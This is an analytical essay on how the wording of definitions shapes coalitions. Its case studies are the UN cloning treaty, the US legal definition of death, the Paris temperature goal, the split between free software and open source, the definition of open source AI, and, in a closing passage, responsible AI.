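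Holding out for a total ban only works for people willing to end up with no ban at all. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Puts Off U.N. Ban on Cloning*, Robert George, a Princeton bioethicist who was advising the American mission, compared the dispute to a game of chicken. He summed up the total-ban side's position as "we would rather tolerate the creation of some human clones" than permit an industry of embryo destruction.

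Some delegations also argued that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would not work. The Philippines expected research laboratories to perfect the technique and produce millions of embryos, until somebody implanted one. The Holy See, which has observer status at the UN, thought it would be practically impossible to enforce a ban on only one kind of cloning. Britain answered that it had enforced such a ban by outlawing reproductive cloning, licensing all embryo research and allowing none on embryos more than 14 days old. But even if the Philippines was right, research cloning would also remain legal in Britain and China without a treaty, so the risk that someone might evade a narrow ban is a poor reason to prefer no ban.

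### Were values the real obstacle?

Governments disagreed about whether an embryo is a human life, so perhaps no definition of cloning could have brought them together. Singapore's delegate put the beginning of human life "at the heart of the problem", according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 11th meeting* (2005).

Much of the record supports this. Unlike most of the people Critch interviewed about consciousness, the delegates knew what divided them. France and Germany had separated reproductive from therapeutic cloning at the outset, and the agenda item named only reproductive cloning. Vague wording was also available. In 1998 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, had adopted a protocol against creating a "human being" genetically identical to another, and left each country to define "human being". Greece told the UN that some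 national ethics committees, including its own, read the protocol as allowing therapeutic cloning. Arsanjani reports that somebody suggested similar wording in the UN talks, and that supporters of a total ban found it unacceptable.

A conflict of values explains why a total ban could not win general support better than it explains why the narrow ban failed, because governments with similar views on embryo research at home took opposite sides on the treaty. In 2004 France passed a law against both kinds of cloning but still sponsored Belgium's draft for a narrow ban, arguing that only a treaty with universal support could work. Norway, which also banned both kinds, supported Costa Rica's draft for a total ban.

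Germany, the most telling case, had some of the world's strictest laws on embryo research when it proposed the narrow treaty. Early in 2003 its parliament, the Bundestag, told the government to change position. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, members from several parties were unhappy that Germany was advocating a treaty that seemed to permit research cloning, at least indirectly. Nothing suggests that Germans had changed their minds about embryos in those two years.

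Both explanations are needed. Each side's values kept it from compromising on research cloning, and the belief that a narrow ban implied permission for research cloning extended the dispute to the one measure everybody supported, a ban on reproductive cloning. Clearer wording might have reassured governments in the middle. Some supporters of a total ban were willing to include language that would let countries such as Britain and China sign, and China offered in 2004 to accept rules on therapeutic cloning within a treaty against reproductive cloning. Clearer wording probably would not have changed the position of the United States, which had rejected Belgium's assurances.

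The UN's legal committee normally decided by consensus, which made it easier for some 40 countries to block the narrow treaty in 2002. Its supporters could have gone ahead without those countries, as the Council of Europe had, but they would have given up the worldwide ban they wanted.

As with "prevention" in English health policy, defining one meaning of "cloning" seemed to sideline another. But opponents of research cloning considered the practice left out of the treaty to be the worse wrong.

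### "Inasmuch as"

After the treaty failed, the negotiators returned to ambiguous wording. The published United Nations declaration calls on states to ban human cloning in all its forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case all cloning is incompatible with dignity and states should ban it all. It can also mean "to the extent that", in which case states should ban only the incompatible forms, and each state can decide which those are. The French and Spanish versions, *dans la mesure où* and *en la medida en que*, are closer to the second reading.

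"Human life" was ambiguous too. Italy had replaced "being" with "life" in earlier wording, a change Costa Rica's delegate called "small but clever". Many people who would not call a week-old embryo a human being would hesitate to deny that it is human life.

Russia and the United States both voted for the text in the legal committee but interpreted it differently. The American delegate said it called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning without delay. The Russian delegate said states would prohibit reproductive cloning while allowing therapeutic cloning to develop under suitable laws. Press reports disagreed in the same way. McCook's report in The Scientist was headlined *UN bans reproductive cloning*, while C-Fam's was headlined *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms*. McCook cites a diplomat who called the text intentionally ambiguous.

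The ambiguous wording won a majority, but far less support than "dignity" had attracted in 1948. China and Brazil cited the vague language as a reason for voting no. According to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005), Britain's delegate acknowledged that some states had voted on the basis that "human life" was ambiguous, but said his country could not support words that might be read as a total ban. After three years of debate, each side knew how the other would use the text. The term "solidarity" had run into the same problem in European asylum policy.

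The declaration seems to have changed little. Britain, Belgium, China and Japan said it would not alter their policies. South Korea had voted against it, yet a health official there found the language vague enough for embryo research to continue. BioNews' *UN cloning declaration will achieve little* criticized it for doing nothing to stop the rogue cloners who had prompted the talks. The practical harm so far appears small, since many countries have banned reproductive cloning themselves and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby has been born. But a scientist who wants to try can still look for a country without such a law, a gap France and Germany had set out to close.

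## The legal definition of death in the United States

Two decades before the cloning negotiations failed, American lawyers and doctors settled a dispute about how to define death. In 1980 they completed the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law for states to adopt. People who disagreed about what death is could accept the Act, and hospitals have used its definition for more than forty years. A committee tried to make the definition more exact in the early 2020s but gave up.

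### Why the law needed a definition

Before mechanical ventilators, a person whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then their heart stopped. With a ventilator, the heart could keep beating after the brain failed. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed treating such patients as dead. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, stresses the practical reasons. Doctors had no accepted way to take a living comatose patient off a ventilator, and organs survived better if surgeons removed them while blood was still flowing.

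In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia took the heart of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a brain haemorrhage, without his family's consent. The family sued for wrongful death and lost in 1972, on the ground that Tucker was already dead because his brain had stopped functioning. In 1970 Kansas had passed the first law recognising brain death, and by 1980 about 25 states had one. These laws followed several models, so in unusual cases a patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in another.

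Three national bodies had each proposed a model definition of death: the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (a group of state-appointed lawyers now called the Uniform Law Commission), the American Medical Association and the American Bar Association. They dropped these for a joint text, the conference's *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980). Under the Act, a person is dead once breathing and circulation have irreversibly stopped, or once there has been "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain", including the brain stem. Doctors must decide "in accordance with accepted medical standards".

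The first criterion covers nearly all deaths, and the second is for patients on ventilators. A patient in a persistent vegetative state has lost consciousness but is not legally dead, because the second criterion applies to the "entire brain" and the patient's brain stem still keeps the lungs working.

The Act does not explain why these conditions amount to death, or which tests doctors should use. In 1972 Alexander Capron and Leon Kass distinguished four levels at which a law could define death: the basic concept (for example, that the body no longer works as an integrated whole), general physiological standards (such as the loss of all brain functions), operational criteria (such as the absence of reflexes) and specific tests (such as shining a light into the patient's eyes). The Act set only the physiological standard, leaving the concept to philosophers and the criteria and tests to doctors.

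### Who could accept the wording

The President's Commission, a federal ethics commission with Capron as its executive director, recommended that every state adopt the Act. In *Defining Death* (1981), the commission reviewed the main concepts of death and concluded that it did not have to choose between them, because they "all yield interpretations consistent with the recommended statute".

Some people thought a body was alive as long as its organs worked as a coordinated whole. They could accept the Act because they believed the brain did the coordinating. The philosopher Robert Veatch thought a person died with the permanent loss of consciousness. The Act was too strict for him, but everyone it classed as dead was dead by his standard too. Religious believers could go on thinking that the soul left the body at some other moment.

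The Act also suited prominent opponents of abortion and euthanasia. Dennis Horan, a leader of the right-to-life movement, supported laws that required the loss of all brain function, including that of the brain stem. Germain Grisez, a pro-life philosopher, expected a correct definition to relieve some of the pressure to legalise euthanasia. The clause on accepted medical standards addressed the concerns of doctors who feared that legislation would stop medical practice from changing, and the American Academy of Neurology endorsed the Act.

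Some people disagreed even then. Two rabbis gave the commission opposite readings of Jewish law. Moses Tendler accepted the loss of all brain function as "physiological decapitation", while J. David Bleich held that the blood had to stop flowing. The commission admitted that it could not fully reconcile the Act with a view like Bleich's. The neonatologist Paul Byrne and two co-authors had argued in 1979 that the brain had to be physically destroyed, since a function that had stopped might return. The commission replied that doctors also declared death without waiting for the heart to decay.

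This agreement was more like the Belmont Report than Critch's march for justice. Many supporters knew they had different reasons, and hospitals could still use the Act to determine which patients were dead.

The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues proposed that the law define death by a single criterion, the loss of all brain functions, with stopped breathing and circulation serving only as evidence of it. Canada's Law Reform Commission published a very similar model in 1981. According to Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, Manitoba was the only province to adopt it, and the federal parliament did not. The American text is law in 37 states by Clinton's count, and the others have similar laws. This is some evidence that leaving the concept of death open helped the American text get adopted, though Canadian legislators may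 have had other reasons for not adopting their model.

### What the bedside tests miss

To diagnose brain death, doctors check that the patient is in a coma with a known cause, has no brain stem reflexes and cannot breathe unaided. They do not check the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control temperature, blood pressure and hormones.

The hypothalamus produces vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. Without it, people pass large amounts of dilute urine, a condition called diabetes insipidus. Neurologists noticed that many brain-dead patients did not have this condition, which suggested that the hypothalamus was still working. One explanation is that part of the hypothalamus's blood supply comes from outside the skull and can continue despite the swelling that cuts off blood to the rest of the brain.

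Bernat reports that up to half of the patients who meet the American Academy of Neurology's criteria keep enough of this function to prevent diabetes insipidus. The figure comes from a 2021 paper by Michael Nair-Collins and Ari Joffe, both critics of current practice. In *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty (2025) found estimates from 9% to 90%, so the true share is very uncertain. Even 9% would be a lot of patients under a law that requires "all functions" to have ceased.

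The academy considers the remaining hormone function inconsequential. Some of its members have also defended the tests by citing the Act's clause on accepted medical standards. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* objects that this confuses the criterion with the tests. The clause lets doctors choose how to find out whether all functions have stopped, but not which functions count. On a plain reading, the objection seems right. The President's Commission did exclude mere activity in scattered cells, but it is hard to describe control of the body's water balance as that.

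So two phrases that had appealed to different supporters turned out to conflict. "All functions of the entire brain" had reassured people such as Horan that the law would not declare living people dead, and "accepted medical standards" had reassured doctors that they would stay in charge of diagnosis. Nobody had to choose between the two phrases as long as the tests seemed to detect what the law required.

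### The attempt at revision

In April 2020 the lawyer and bioethicist Thaddeus Pope, the neurologist Ariane Lewis and two colleagues sent the Uniform Law Commission a proposal to revise the Act. The commission appointed a study committee that year and a drafting committee in 2021. It invited more than 100 people as observers, including representatives of medical, organ procurement and advocacy organisations.

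*The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (Lewis, 2022) lists the questions the drafters faced. Besides the hypothalamus, they had to consider which medical standards counted as accepted, whether "permanent" should replace "irreversible", whether doctors needed consent to test for brain death, and what to do when a family objected.

"Irreversible" means that nobody could restore the function, while "permanent" means that it will not return by itself and nobody will try to restore it. The difference matters for organ donors whose hearts have stopped, because doctors usually declare them dead about five minutes after circulation stops, when resuscitation might still restart the heart but nobody will attempt it. Their circulation has stopped permanently but perhaps not irreversibly, so under the strict reading they may still be alive when surgery begins. Capron later told Bernat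 that the people behind the 1980 text had not noticed the distinction and had meant "permanent".

The dispute over consent was mostly about the apnea test, in which doctors disconnect the ventilator and let carbon dioxide build up to see whether the patient tries to breathe. Supporters of a consent rule say the test can harm an injured brain, and that the patient is legally alive when it starts. Opponents say doctors must be able to find out whether a patient is dead, and that a family's refusal would prevent this. According to Fitzsimmons and colleagues, courts in Virginia and Nevada have ruled that doctors do not need consent, while courts in Montana and Kansas have ruled that they do.

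By June 2023 the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Determination of Death Act (20__)* (2023), a draft for discussion, offered states two definitions to choose from. One kept the old wording. The other required permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of brain stem reflexes, which would have matched the bedside tests. Each state could also add sections giving families notice, time to gather at the bedside, or a right to object in advance to a brain-based declaration of death, so state laws could have differed even though the act was meant to make them uniform.

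Commenters disagreed about the revision. Craig Treptow (2023), in *Potential revision of the Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA)*, wrote for the Catholic Medical Association that the existing Act had always "lacked sound science". Texas Right to Life opposed the revised act, and disability organisations and National Right to Life also sent comments, according to a list kept by the Bopp Law Firm. Among doctors, the neurologists' academy wanted the law to list the three findings it tests for, while the American College of Physicians wanted to keep the whole-brain standard.

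In late September 2023 the commission paused the work indefinitely. The drafters said in their announcement, which Clinton quotes, that they would "continue to hope mid-level principles will become apparent". They used "mid-level principles" to mean rules that people with different philosophies could share.

### A majority for "revision"

Lewis reviewed the comments that 41 organisations sent the commission between January and July 2023. NYU Langone Health, where Lewis works, reports that 34 of the organisations (83%) favoured revising the Act. These were all 22 advocacy organisations, ten of the 15 medical organisations and two of the four organ procurement organisations.

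But they wanted opposite revisions. The medical and procurement organisations generally wanted to change the law to fit the tests, without requiring consent or letting families opt out. Many of the advocacy organisations, and some religious medical ones, wanted the law to require that the whole brain had stopped functioning, or to drop brain death altogether. They also wanted families to have the right to refuse the tests and the diagnosis. According to *Brain death debates*, more than 100 scholars had already endorsed a 2021 statement that supported revising the Act but opposed a revision then under discussion.

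"Revision" had itself become a rallying term, so the 83% is almost no evidence of whether any particular text could have passed. The survey also counts only organisations that chose to write in, and gives a small campaign group the same weight as a national medical society. Lewis favoured revision but reported the division plainly.

### Did new facts cause the deadlock?

In *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's article, the Harvard bioethicist and paediatrician Robert Truog blames a change in the science. He argues that the original Act rested on the belief that the brain keeps the body's functions integrated, so that biological death soon follows brain death. During the committee's deliberations it became clear that biological life can continue for years after brain death, and the members could not agree on what this implied.

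The 1981 report supports the first part of this account. The President's Commission wrote that the heart of an adult without brain function usually stopped within two to ten days, even with a ventilator. It had heard the objection that such patients still regulated their temperature and blood pressure and were therefore dying, not dead. It answered in part that machines could not replace the many functions of the brain stem.

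The best-known counterexample is Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old whom doctors declared brain-dead in 2013. Her family kept her on life support for years, and she grew and went through puberty. In 1981, people who thought death was the loss of bodily integration could have agreed about nearly every patient with people who thought it was the permanent loss of consciousness. In McMath's case, people with the first view have reason to say that she was alive, while people with the second can still say she was dead.

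McMath's case is ambiguous, however. Pope believes that her doctors followed the proper guidelines, but that the guidelines could not establish whether all her brain functions had stopped. If some continued, her survival shows that the tests are incomplete, not that a body can live for years without any brain function.

Truog's explanation also leaves out that critics had challenged the integration theory in print two decades before the drafters met, and that the disputes over consent and religious objections would exist regardless of the biology. Even so, it explains why many people who could share a definition in 1981 could not agree on a new one, since they had agreed only on which patients were dead and never on what death was.

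### Leave it alone or fix it

Peter Langrock, a Vermont lawyer, was an ex officio member of the committee that prepared the 1980 Act and also served on the one that tried to revise it. "If it's not broke, don't fix it," he told the American broadcaster NPR (Stein 2024, *Debate simmers over when doctors should declare brain death*). In *The Language of the UDDA is Sufficiently Precise and Pragmatic* (Wijdicks and Burkle 2024), the neurologist Eelco Wijdicks and a colleague likewise call the failure to revise the Act "a necessary success" and predict legal confusion across the states if anyone upends it.

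They worry that a revised model would have to go through the state legislatures again. The 2023 draft told each state to repeal the old Act as it adopted the new one. Legislators considering such a bill could add exemptions, drop the brain criterion or bring in the politics of abortion. Bernat reports that a few members of the commission thought this might be "playing with fire". The three leaders of the drafting effort, Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), make a milder point in *By Statute or by Common Law?*, writing that revising an existing law faces different hurdles from drafting one where hardly any exists. Nobody knows how large the risk was, because the commission stopped before any legislature had a text to vote on.

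Lewis argues the opposite in *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer*, an opinion article for Scientific American. When a family refuses the tests or wants the ventilator kept on, most states give doctors no legal guidance, and some of these disputes end in long lawsuits. Leaving the Act's model text unchanged has not kept state laws uniform on such questions either. New Jersey exempts patients whose religion rejects brain death, California and New York require hospitals to accommodate objections for a reasonable time, and Nevada generally requires doctors to end life support within 24 hours. Nevada also wrote the neurologists' guidelines into its law after a court case over what counted as accepted standards.

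The harm so far seems real but limited. Thumma and colleagues put brain death at less than half of one percent of American deaths, and Fitzsimmons and colleagues say that families rarely seek exemptions. Truog told Stein that no correctly diagnosed patient had ever regained consciousness. A stricter law could also do harm, since requiring tests of the hypothalamus could sharply reduce the number of organ donors. On this evidence, the commission was probably right not to send out a text that its own participants would have fought in the legislatures, though that decision does little to help doctors when a family refuses the apnea test.

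Late in 2023 the American Academy of Neurology went ahead without the legislators and issued guidelines that replaced "irreversible" with "permanent" and reaffirmed that doctors may declare brain death while hormone function persists. These were two of the changes the drafting committee had been unable to agree on. Fitzsimmons and colleagues argue that a professional body cannot override state law, and that doctors who follow the guidelines may be liable for declaring living patients dead. They would keep the Act's wording and improve the tests. *Integrity in the Determination of Brain Death* (2024), a Catholic statement, calls the failed revision evidence of a "decisive breakdown in the public consensus" on death and organ donation.

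In December 2025 Clinton argued that a revision would eventually become unavoidable and would need a firmer philosophical basis than the 1980 text. Such a revision would make the law more coherent in cases like McMath's. It would also require legislators to choose between concepts of death, which the President's Commission had carefully avoided doing, now that the two sides know much better which patients they disagree about.

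## The climate temperature goal and open source software

The American law defining death kept its supporters by leaving a hard question open. Climate negotiators and programmers each took a bigger risk by making a loose term more exact. Nearly all governments still joined the resulting climate agreement, and the programmers went on sharing code after some of them adopted a new name. So precision does not always break a coalition, though it left some people worse off in both cases.

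### From "dangerous" to 1.5°C

In 1992 governments agreed on the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Its objective, stated in Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would "prevent dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". Article 1 defines "climate change", "climate system" and "adverse effects", but the negotiators never defined "dangerous".

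An island state could therefore call half a metre of sea-level rise dangerous, while an oil exporter could point out that the same article protects economic development. *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a review of attempts to interpret the phrase, found that specific examples of dangerous change suggested limits from 1 to 4°C of warming.

The 2°C figure came from an economist, William Nordhaus, who remarked in passing in 1977 that warming of more than two or three degrees would take the planet outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* quotes two researchers who call this remark "perhaps the first suggestion" of two degrees as a policy limit. The European Union adopted the figure in 1996. A group of leaders put it into the 2009 Copenhagen Accord as "the scientific view", although the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific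 panel, had never said how much warming was dangerous. Scientists can estimate the effects of each degree of warming, but somebody else has to decide how much harm to accept. The convention's members formally adopted 2°C at Cancún in 2010.

Many countries thought 2°C was too high. Small island states had campaigned for 1.5°C since before Copenhagen, with the slogan "1.5 to stay alive", and many of the poorest countries joined them. By 2015 more than two-thirds of the convention's members objected to 2°C as the core of the long-term goal. At the Paris conference that December, Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, brought together rich and poor countries, including the United States and the EU's members, in support of a mention of 1.5°C. Saudi Arabia was among the states that resisted.

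In the Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming to "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue "efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The University of Leeds points out that people now hear more about 1.5°C than about 2°C, the limit negotiators had worked towards for nearly two decades.

### Why almost everyone stayed

The most likely explanation is that governments set a precise goal for the world but let each country decide its own contribution. Every member of the Paris Agreement has to submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. Each pledge is supposed to go further than the last, but the government decides what goes into it, and the agreement has no penalty for missing it. India could therefore endorse the 1.5°C goal without accepting any limit on how much coal it burned.

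A change to the text on the last day in Paris supports this explanation. The final draft said that rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. American lawyers thought this would create a binding duty and that the treaty would then need approval from the Senate, where it would have failed. The organisers changed "shall" to "should", presenting this as the correction of a typing error, and the conference adopted the text. The United States had already accepted the temperature goal, but a binding duty to adopt its own emissions target could have kept it out of the treaty.

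The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is a rough comparison. It had no temperature goal, but it gave each industrialised country a binding emissions target. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that did not also bind developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target, and Japan and Russia refused to take on new ones. Other conditions had also changed by the time of the Paris Agreement in 2015, when solar power was much cheaper and China was far more willing to limit its emissions. Still, the coalition lost members under Kyoto's vague goal and exact, binding targets, and kept nearly all of them under Paris's more exact goal and voluntary targets.

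It also helped that the goal stayed partly vague despite its numbers. Governments did not settle how far below 2°C "well below" is, how hard they must try for 1.5°C, or whether the world may pass 1.5°C and come back down. An island state could cite 1.5°C while an oil exporter cited 2°C. But vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, because the goal behind Kyoto was even vaguer and countries left anyway.

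The United States, the main defector from the Paris Agreement, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. When President Trump announced the first withdrawal, he complained about what the agreement would cost American workers and taxpayers, not about the use of a number to define "dangerous".

### What voluntary pledges cost

Countries' pledges fall short of the goal. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world could no longer avoid a substantial breach of 1.5°C. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), even on the best remaining path, warming would peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century before falling. That path requires cutting emissions to 45% below their 2025 level by 2035, but the cut would be 11 to 15% if every country kept its pledge.

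The gap in 2035 is equivalent to 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than a quarter of the world's 2025 emissions. That figure already assumes that poor countries receive the outside help that some of their pledges depend on. The gap is still 6 billion tonnes for a path that only keeps warming below 2°C.

UNEP expects about 2.6°C of warming this century if governments keep their commitments, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5°C under the same condition. The science magazine Eos reported then that the American withdrawal was expected to cancel about 0.1°C of the projected improvement. Climate Action Tracker, an independent research group, also projects 2.6°C under the 2030 and 2035 targets, and 2.7°C under current policies, in its *Warming Projections Global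 Update* (2026). It finds that action has essentially stalled for five years.

Blaming the whole gap on voluntary pledges would be unfair, because binding targets might have produced a treaty with far fewer members. Projections were also worse before Paris, and UNEP sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions since then. But part of the improvement would have come without any agreement, because solar and wind power grew faster than even optimistic forecasts predicted.

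A numerical goal makes failure measurable, whereas nobody could have calculated the distance between the pledges and "dangerous interference". But it still leaves room for interpretation. UNEP used to measure the gap against a path with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, which would put the 2035 gap at 25 billion tonnes. In the summary reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP says it has redefined the gap around the "lowest possible" overshoot, which it still considers compatible with the Paris goal. The new measure is sensible because the old path is no longer achievable, but it reduces the reported gap by more than a third without cutting any emissions.

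Judges have since begun to settle what governments left open. On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion at the General Assembly's request. According to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*, the 15 judges held unanimously that 1.5°C should count as the "primary temperature goal" and that states must make "adequate contributions" to achieving it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) adds that the court did not regard even 1.5°C as safe.

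The opinion does not bind governments, but campaigners and vulnerable states can use it in other courts. It also bears on countries' freedom to choose their own pledges, which probably kept them in the agreement. If national courts start ruling that pledges are inadequate, the duties will become more exact, and we may find out how many states accepted the goal only because they had that freedom.

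### From "free software" to "open source"

Software companies have often sold programs without the source code, the text that programmers write and can change. In 1983 Richard Stallman, then a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started a project to write an operating system that anyone could run, study, change and share. He called such software "free software", and he thought that denying users those freedoms wronged them. But "free" also means without charge, so Stallman has repeatedly had to explain that he means free as in free speech, not free beer.

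In January 1998 Netscape announced it would publish the source code of its web browser. The next month a handful of advocates met in California to work out how to persuade other companies to do the same. One of them, Christine Peterson, suggested the term "open source" because newcomers kept assuming that the "free" in "free software" referred to price. Two programmers, Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens, then founded the Open Source Initiative to promote the term.

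They also gave it a written definition, which Perens adapted from the guidelines of Debian, a free operating system built by volunteers. To count as open source, a program must come with its source code, and its licence must let anyone change it and pass it on, including for money. The licence may not discriminate between users or uses, so a program is not open source if its licence bars businesses or genetics laboratories from using it. The initiative publishes a list of licences that qualify.

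Stallman refused to switch to "open source." He pointed out that this term is ambiguous too, since it can sound as if it only means that people can read the code. His more important objection was that the new name dropped the ethical aim. Raymond and others told companies that open source produced better software, but a company that accepts this argument has no reason to turn down a closed program that works better. Stallman wanted users to care about their freedom even when it was inconvenient.

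The two camps still accepted almost the same licences, so people who cared about freedom could work on the same program as people who cared about reliability. The split was closer to the Belmont Report than to the cloning talks, because people with different reasons could agree on what to do. Stallman wrote that the camps disagreed on basic principles but mostly agreed in practice and worked together on many projects.

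Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity on the free software side, has helped hold the camps together. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) recalls spending months of work over thirty years keeping them in "basic congruence", at least in public. Until 2024, Kühn could tell people that anything the initiative called open source gave them all the rights they deserved. This account is good evidence that the camps cooperated, because Kühn is a critic of the initiative, but it also shows that the cooperation took effort.

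The ethical difference occasionally mattered in practice. TiVo sold television recorders that ran on Linux, the best-known open source operating system. It published its changes to the code, but the recorders would not run versions that users had modified. Stallman's foundation rewrote its main licence in 2007 to prevent this. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw nothing wrong with TiVo's approach and left Linux under the old licence, but the two sides went on using each other's software.

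Open source later spread throughout the industry. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* cites a Harvard Business School working paper, which estimated that writing widely used open source software once would cost $4.15 billion, and that the companies using it would spend $8.8 trillion if each had to replace it. The initiative gives much of the credit to stable, well-defined licences. That is plausible, since a company's lawyers can approve a familiar licence without reviewing new terms for every program. But the figures measure how much companies depend on the software, not how much the new name contributed to its spread, and Linux was already spreading before the name was adopted in 1998.

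There is also some evidence for Stallman's worry. *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026), by the research firm RedMonk, reports from an industry conference in May 2026 that developers now take open source for granted. Many cannot remember a time when it was not the dominant approach, and defending the exact definition strikes them as "quaint at best and pedantic at worst". RedMonk wonders who will defend it when the older generation retires.

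### Does open source AI need open data?

That definition is hard to apply to artificial intelligence. It requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, and it is not obvious what that form is for an AI model. Developers write code that trains the model on large amounts of data, and the training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Some companies, including Meta with its Llama models, published the weights under restrictive terms, did not release the training data, and called the result open source.

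The Open Source Initiative spent more than two years consulting on a separate definition for open source AI and published version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. To meet it, a developer has to release the weights and the complete code used to train and run the system. The developer also has to describe the training data in enough detail that a skilled person "can build a substantially equivalent system" (quoted in Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2025).

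How much the developer must release depends on the kind of data, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. The developer must publish any data that others may legally copy and share, and must say where to get data that is publicly visible or for sale. For data that nobody may share, such as patients' records, the developer only has to provide a detailed description.

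The security expert Bruce Schneier called the definition "terrible". He argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that the training data is the source code in a neural network, so a system with secret data cannot be open source. Kühn complained that the public would not be able to reproduce the systems. The initiative replied that the volunteers it consulted had judged the training and data-processing code more important for modifying a system than access to the data. It also argued that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche, and said it wanted open source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where data cannot legally be shared.

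Each side has a point, but about different tasks. Suppose a hospital has a model that reads X-rays. To adapt it to a new scanner, the hospital can continue training it on its own images, without the originals. If the model keeps missing fractures in children, though, the hospital will want to know how many children were in the training data and whether their scans were mislabelled. A description might answer the first question, but the second probably requires the scans. Open source is supposed to let people study a system as well as change it, so the critics' case is stronger than the initiative allows. But a definition that requires releasing the training data can't make it legal to publish patients' scans.

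Kühn also objected that the initiative had defined open source AI too early, when it had only a few systems to look at. Programmers had used and argued about free software for many years before anyone wrote the Open Source Definition. Kühn thought it would take at least a decade to work out where to draw the line for AI, and wanted the text reissued as "recommendations". He warned that once companies relied on version 1.0, the initiative would find it almost impossible to tell them their systems no longer qualified.

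The initiative lost some of its oldest allies because its definition required too little, but the definition still required more than the best-known companies would accept. When volunteers tested it on existing models, only five passed, including OLMo from the research institute AI2 and Google's T5. Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed.

The definition had at least 20 endorsing organisations, including Mozilla and the Eclipse Foundation, according to *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024). But the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2024) declared consensus "already dead on the record". A year later, Perens, the initiative's co-founder, told FOSS Force (2025) that most AI vendors had not accepted its authority and that companies were still calling closed systems open. Amanda Brock, who runs the British industry body OpenUK, said her organisation now avoids the term "open source AI"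 wherever it can.

The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) explains why the initiative could not leave the term vague. The EU's AI Act exempts some open source systems from its rules, so a company may escape legal duties by using the label. The report also defends a single threshold that a system either passes or fails. The Linux Foundation, which supports many of the largest open source projects, had proposed three levels of openness instead. Grades would have let more developers claim some openness, but a legislator who grants an exemption would still have to decide which grade is enough.

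In December 2026 the definition was still at version 1.0, judging by the menu on the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026). The initiative had begun a series of meetings that October on the definition's impact and how to apply it. RedMonk reported no consensus on data licences, or even on who should decide about them. Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the AI company Pleias, wrote in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* (2026) that open source AI does not exist in the sense that open source software does.

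Developers who publish only their weights can call their models "open-weight", a more modest name that has caught on and that the Open Source Initiative also uses. Its *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used open models carry a licence the initiative has approved, though a model can carry such a licence without meeting the initiative's AI definition. The new name has reduced the confusion but not ended it, because people still often use "open-weight" and "open source" interchangeably.

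### Why 1998 went better than 2024

In 1998 the people who wanted to win over companies took a new name and left "free software" to Stallman. Both camps accepted nearly the same licences, so they had little to argue about except their reasons, and programmers could ignore that argument. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative and Meta disagreed about which systems qualified as "open source", and both wanted to use the term. The initiative also had no trademark on it that could stop Meta. A faction can apparently leave under a new name without ending practical cooperation, as long as the two groups still want much the same things done. The group that stays behind may still lose influence, as Stallman's did when companies adopted the code without the ethics.

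The climate coalition had no such agreement about what to do. Its members shared a temperature goal, but each kept the right to decide its own contribution. A nearly worldwide coalition could share an exact goal on those terms, but the arrangement has left the world heading for about 2.6°C of warming.

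## Responsible and trustworthy AI: from principles to law

Between about 2016 and 2020, companies, governments and their critics all adopted the phrase "responsible AI", along with "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI". Unlike "open source", "responsible AI" had no written definition that companies had to take into account.

Supporters of responsible and trustworthy AI had different reasons for backing it. Companies wanted customers and employees to trust them, and some hoped that promising good conduct would keep legislators from regulating them. Google published its AI principles in June 2018, two months after thousands of its employees had protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. European officials hoped that ethical technology would sell. Campaign groups such as Amnesty International could hold companies to their promises. So Accenture, a consultancy selling advice, and the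 Université de Montréal, which had consulted the public, could both publish frameworks for responsible AI.

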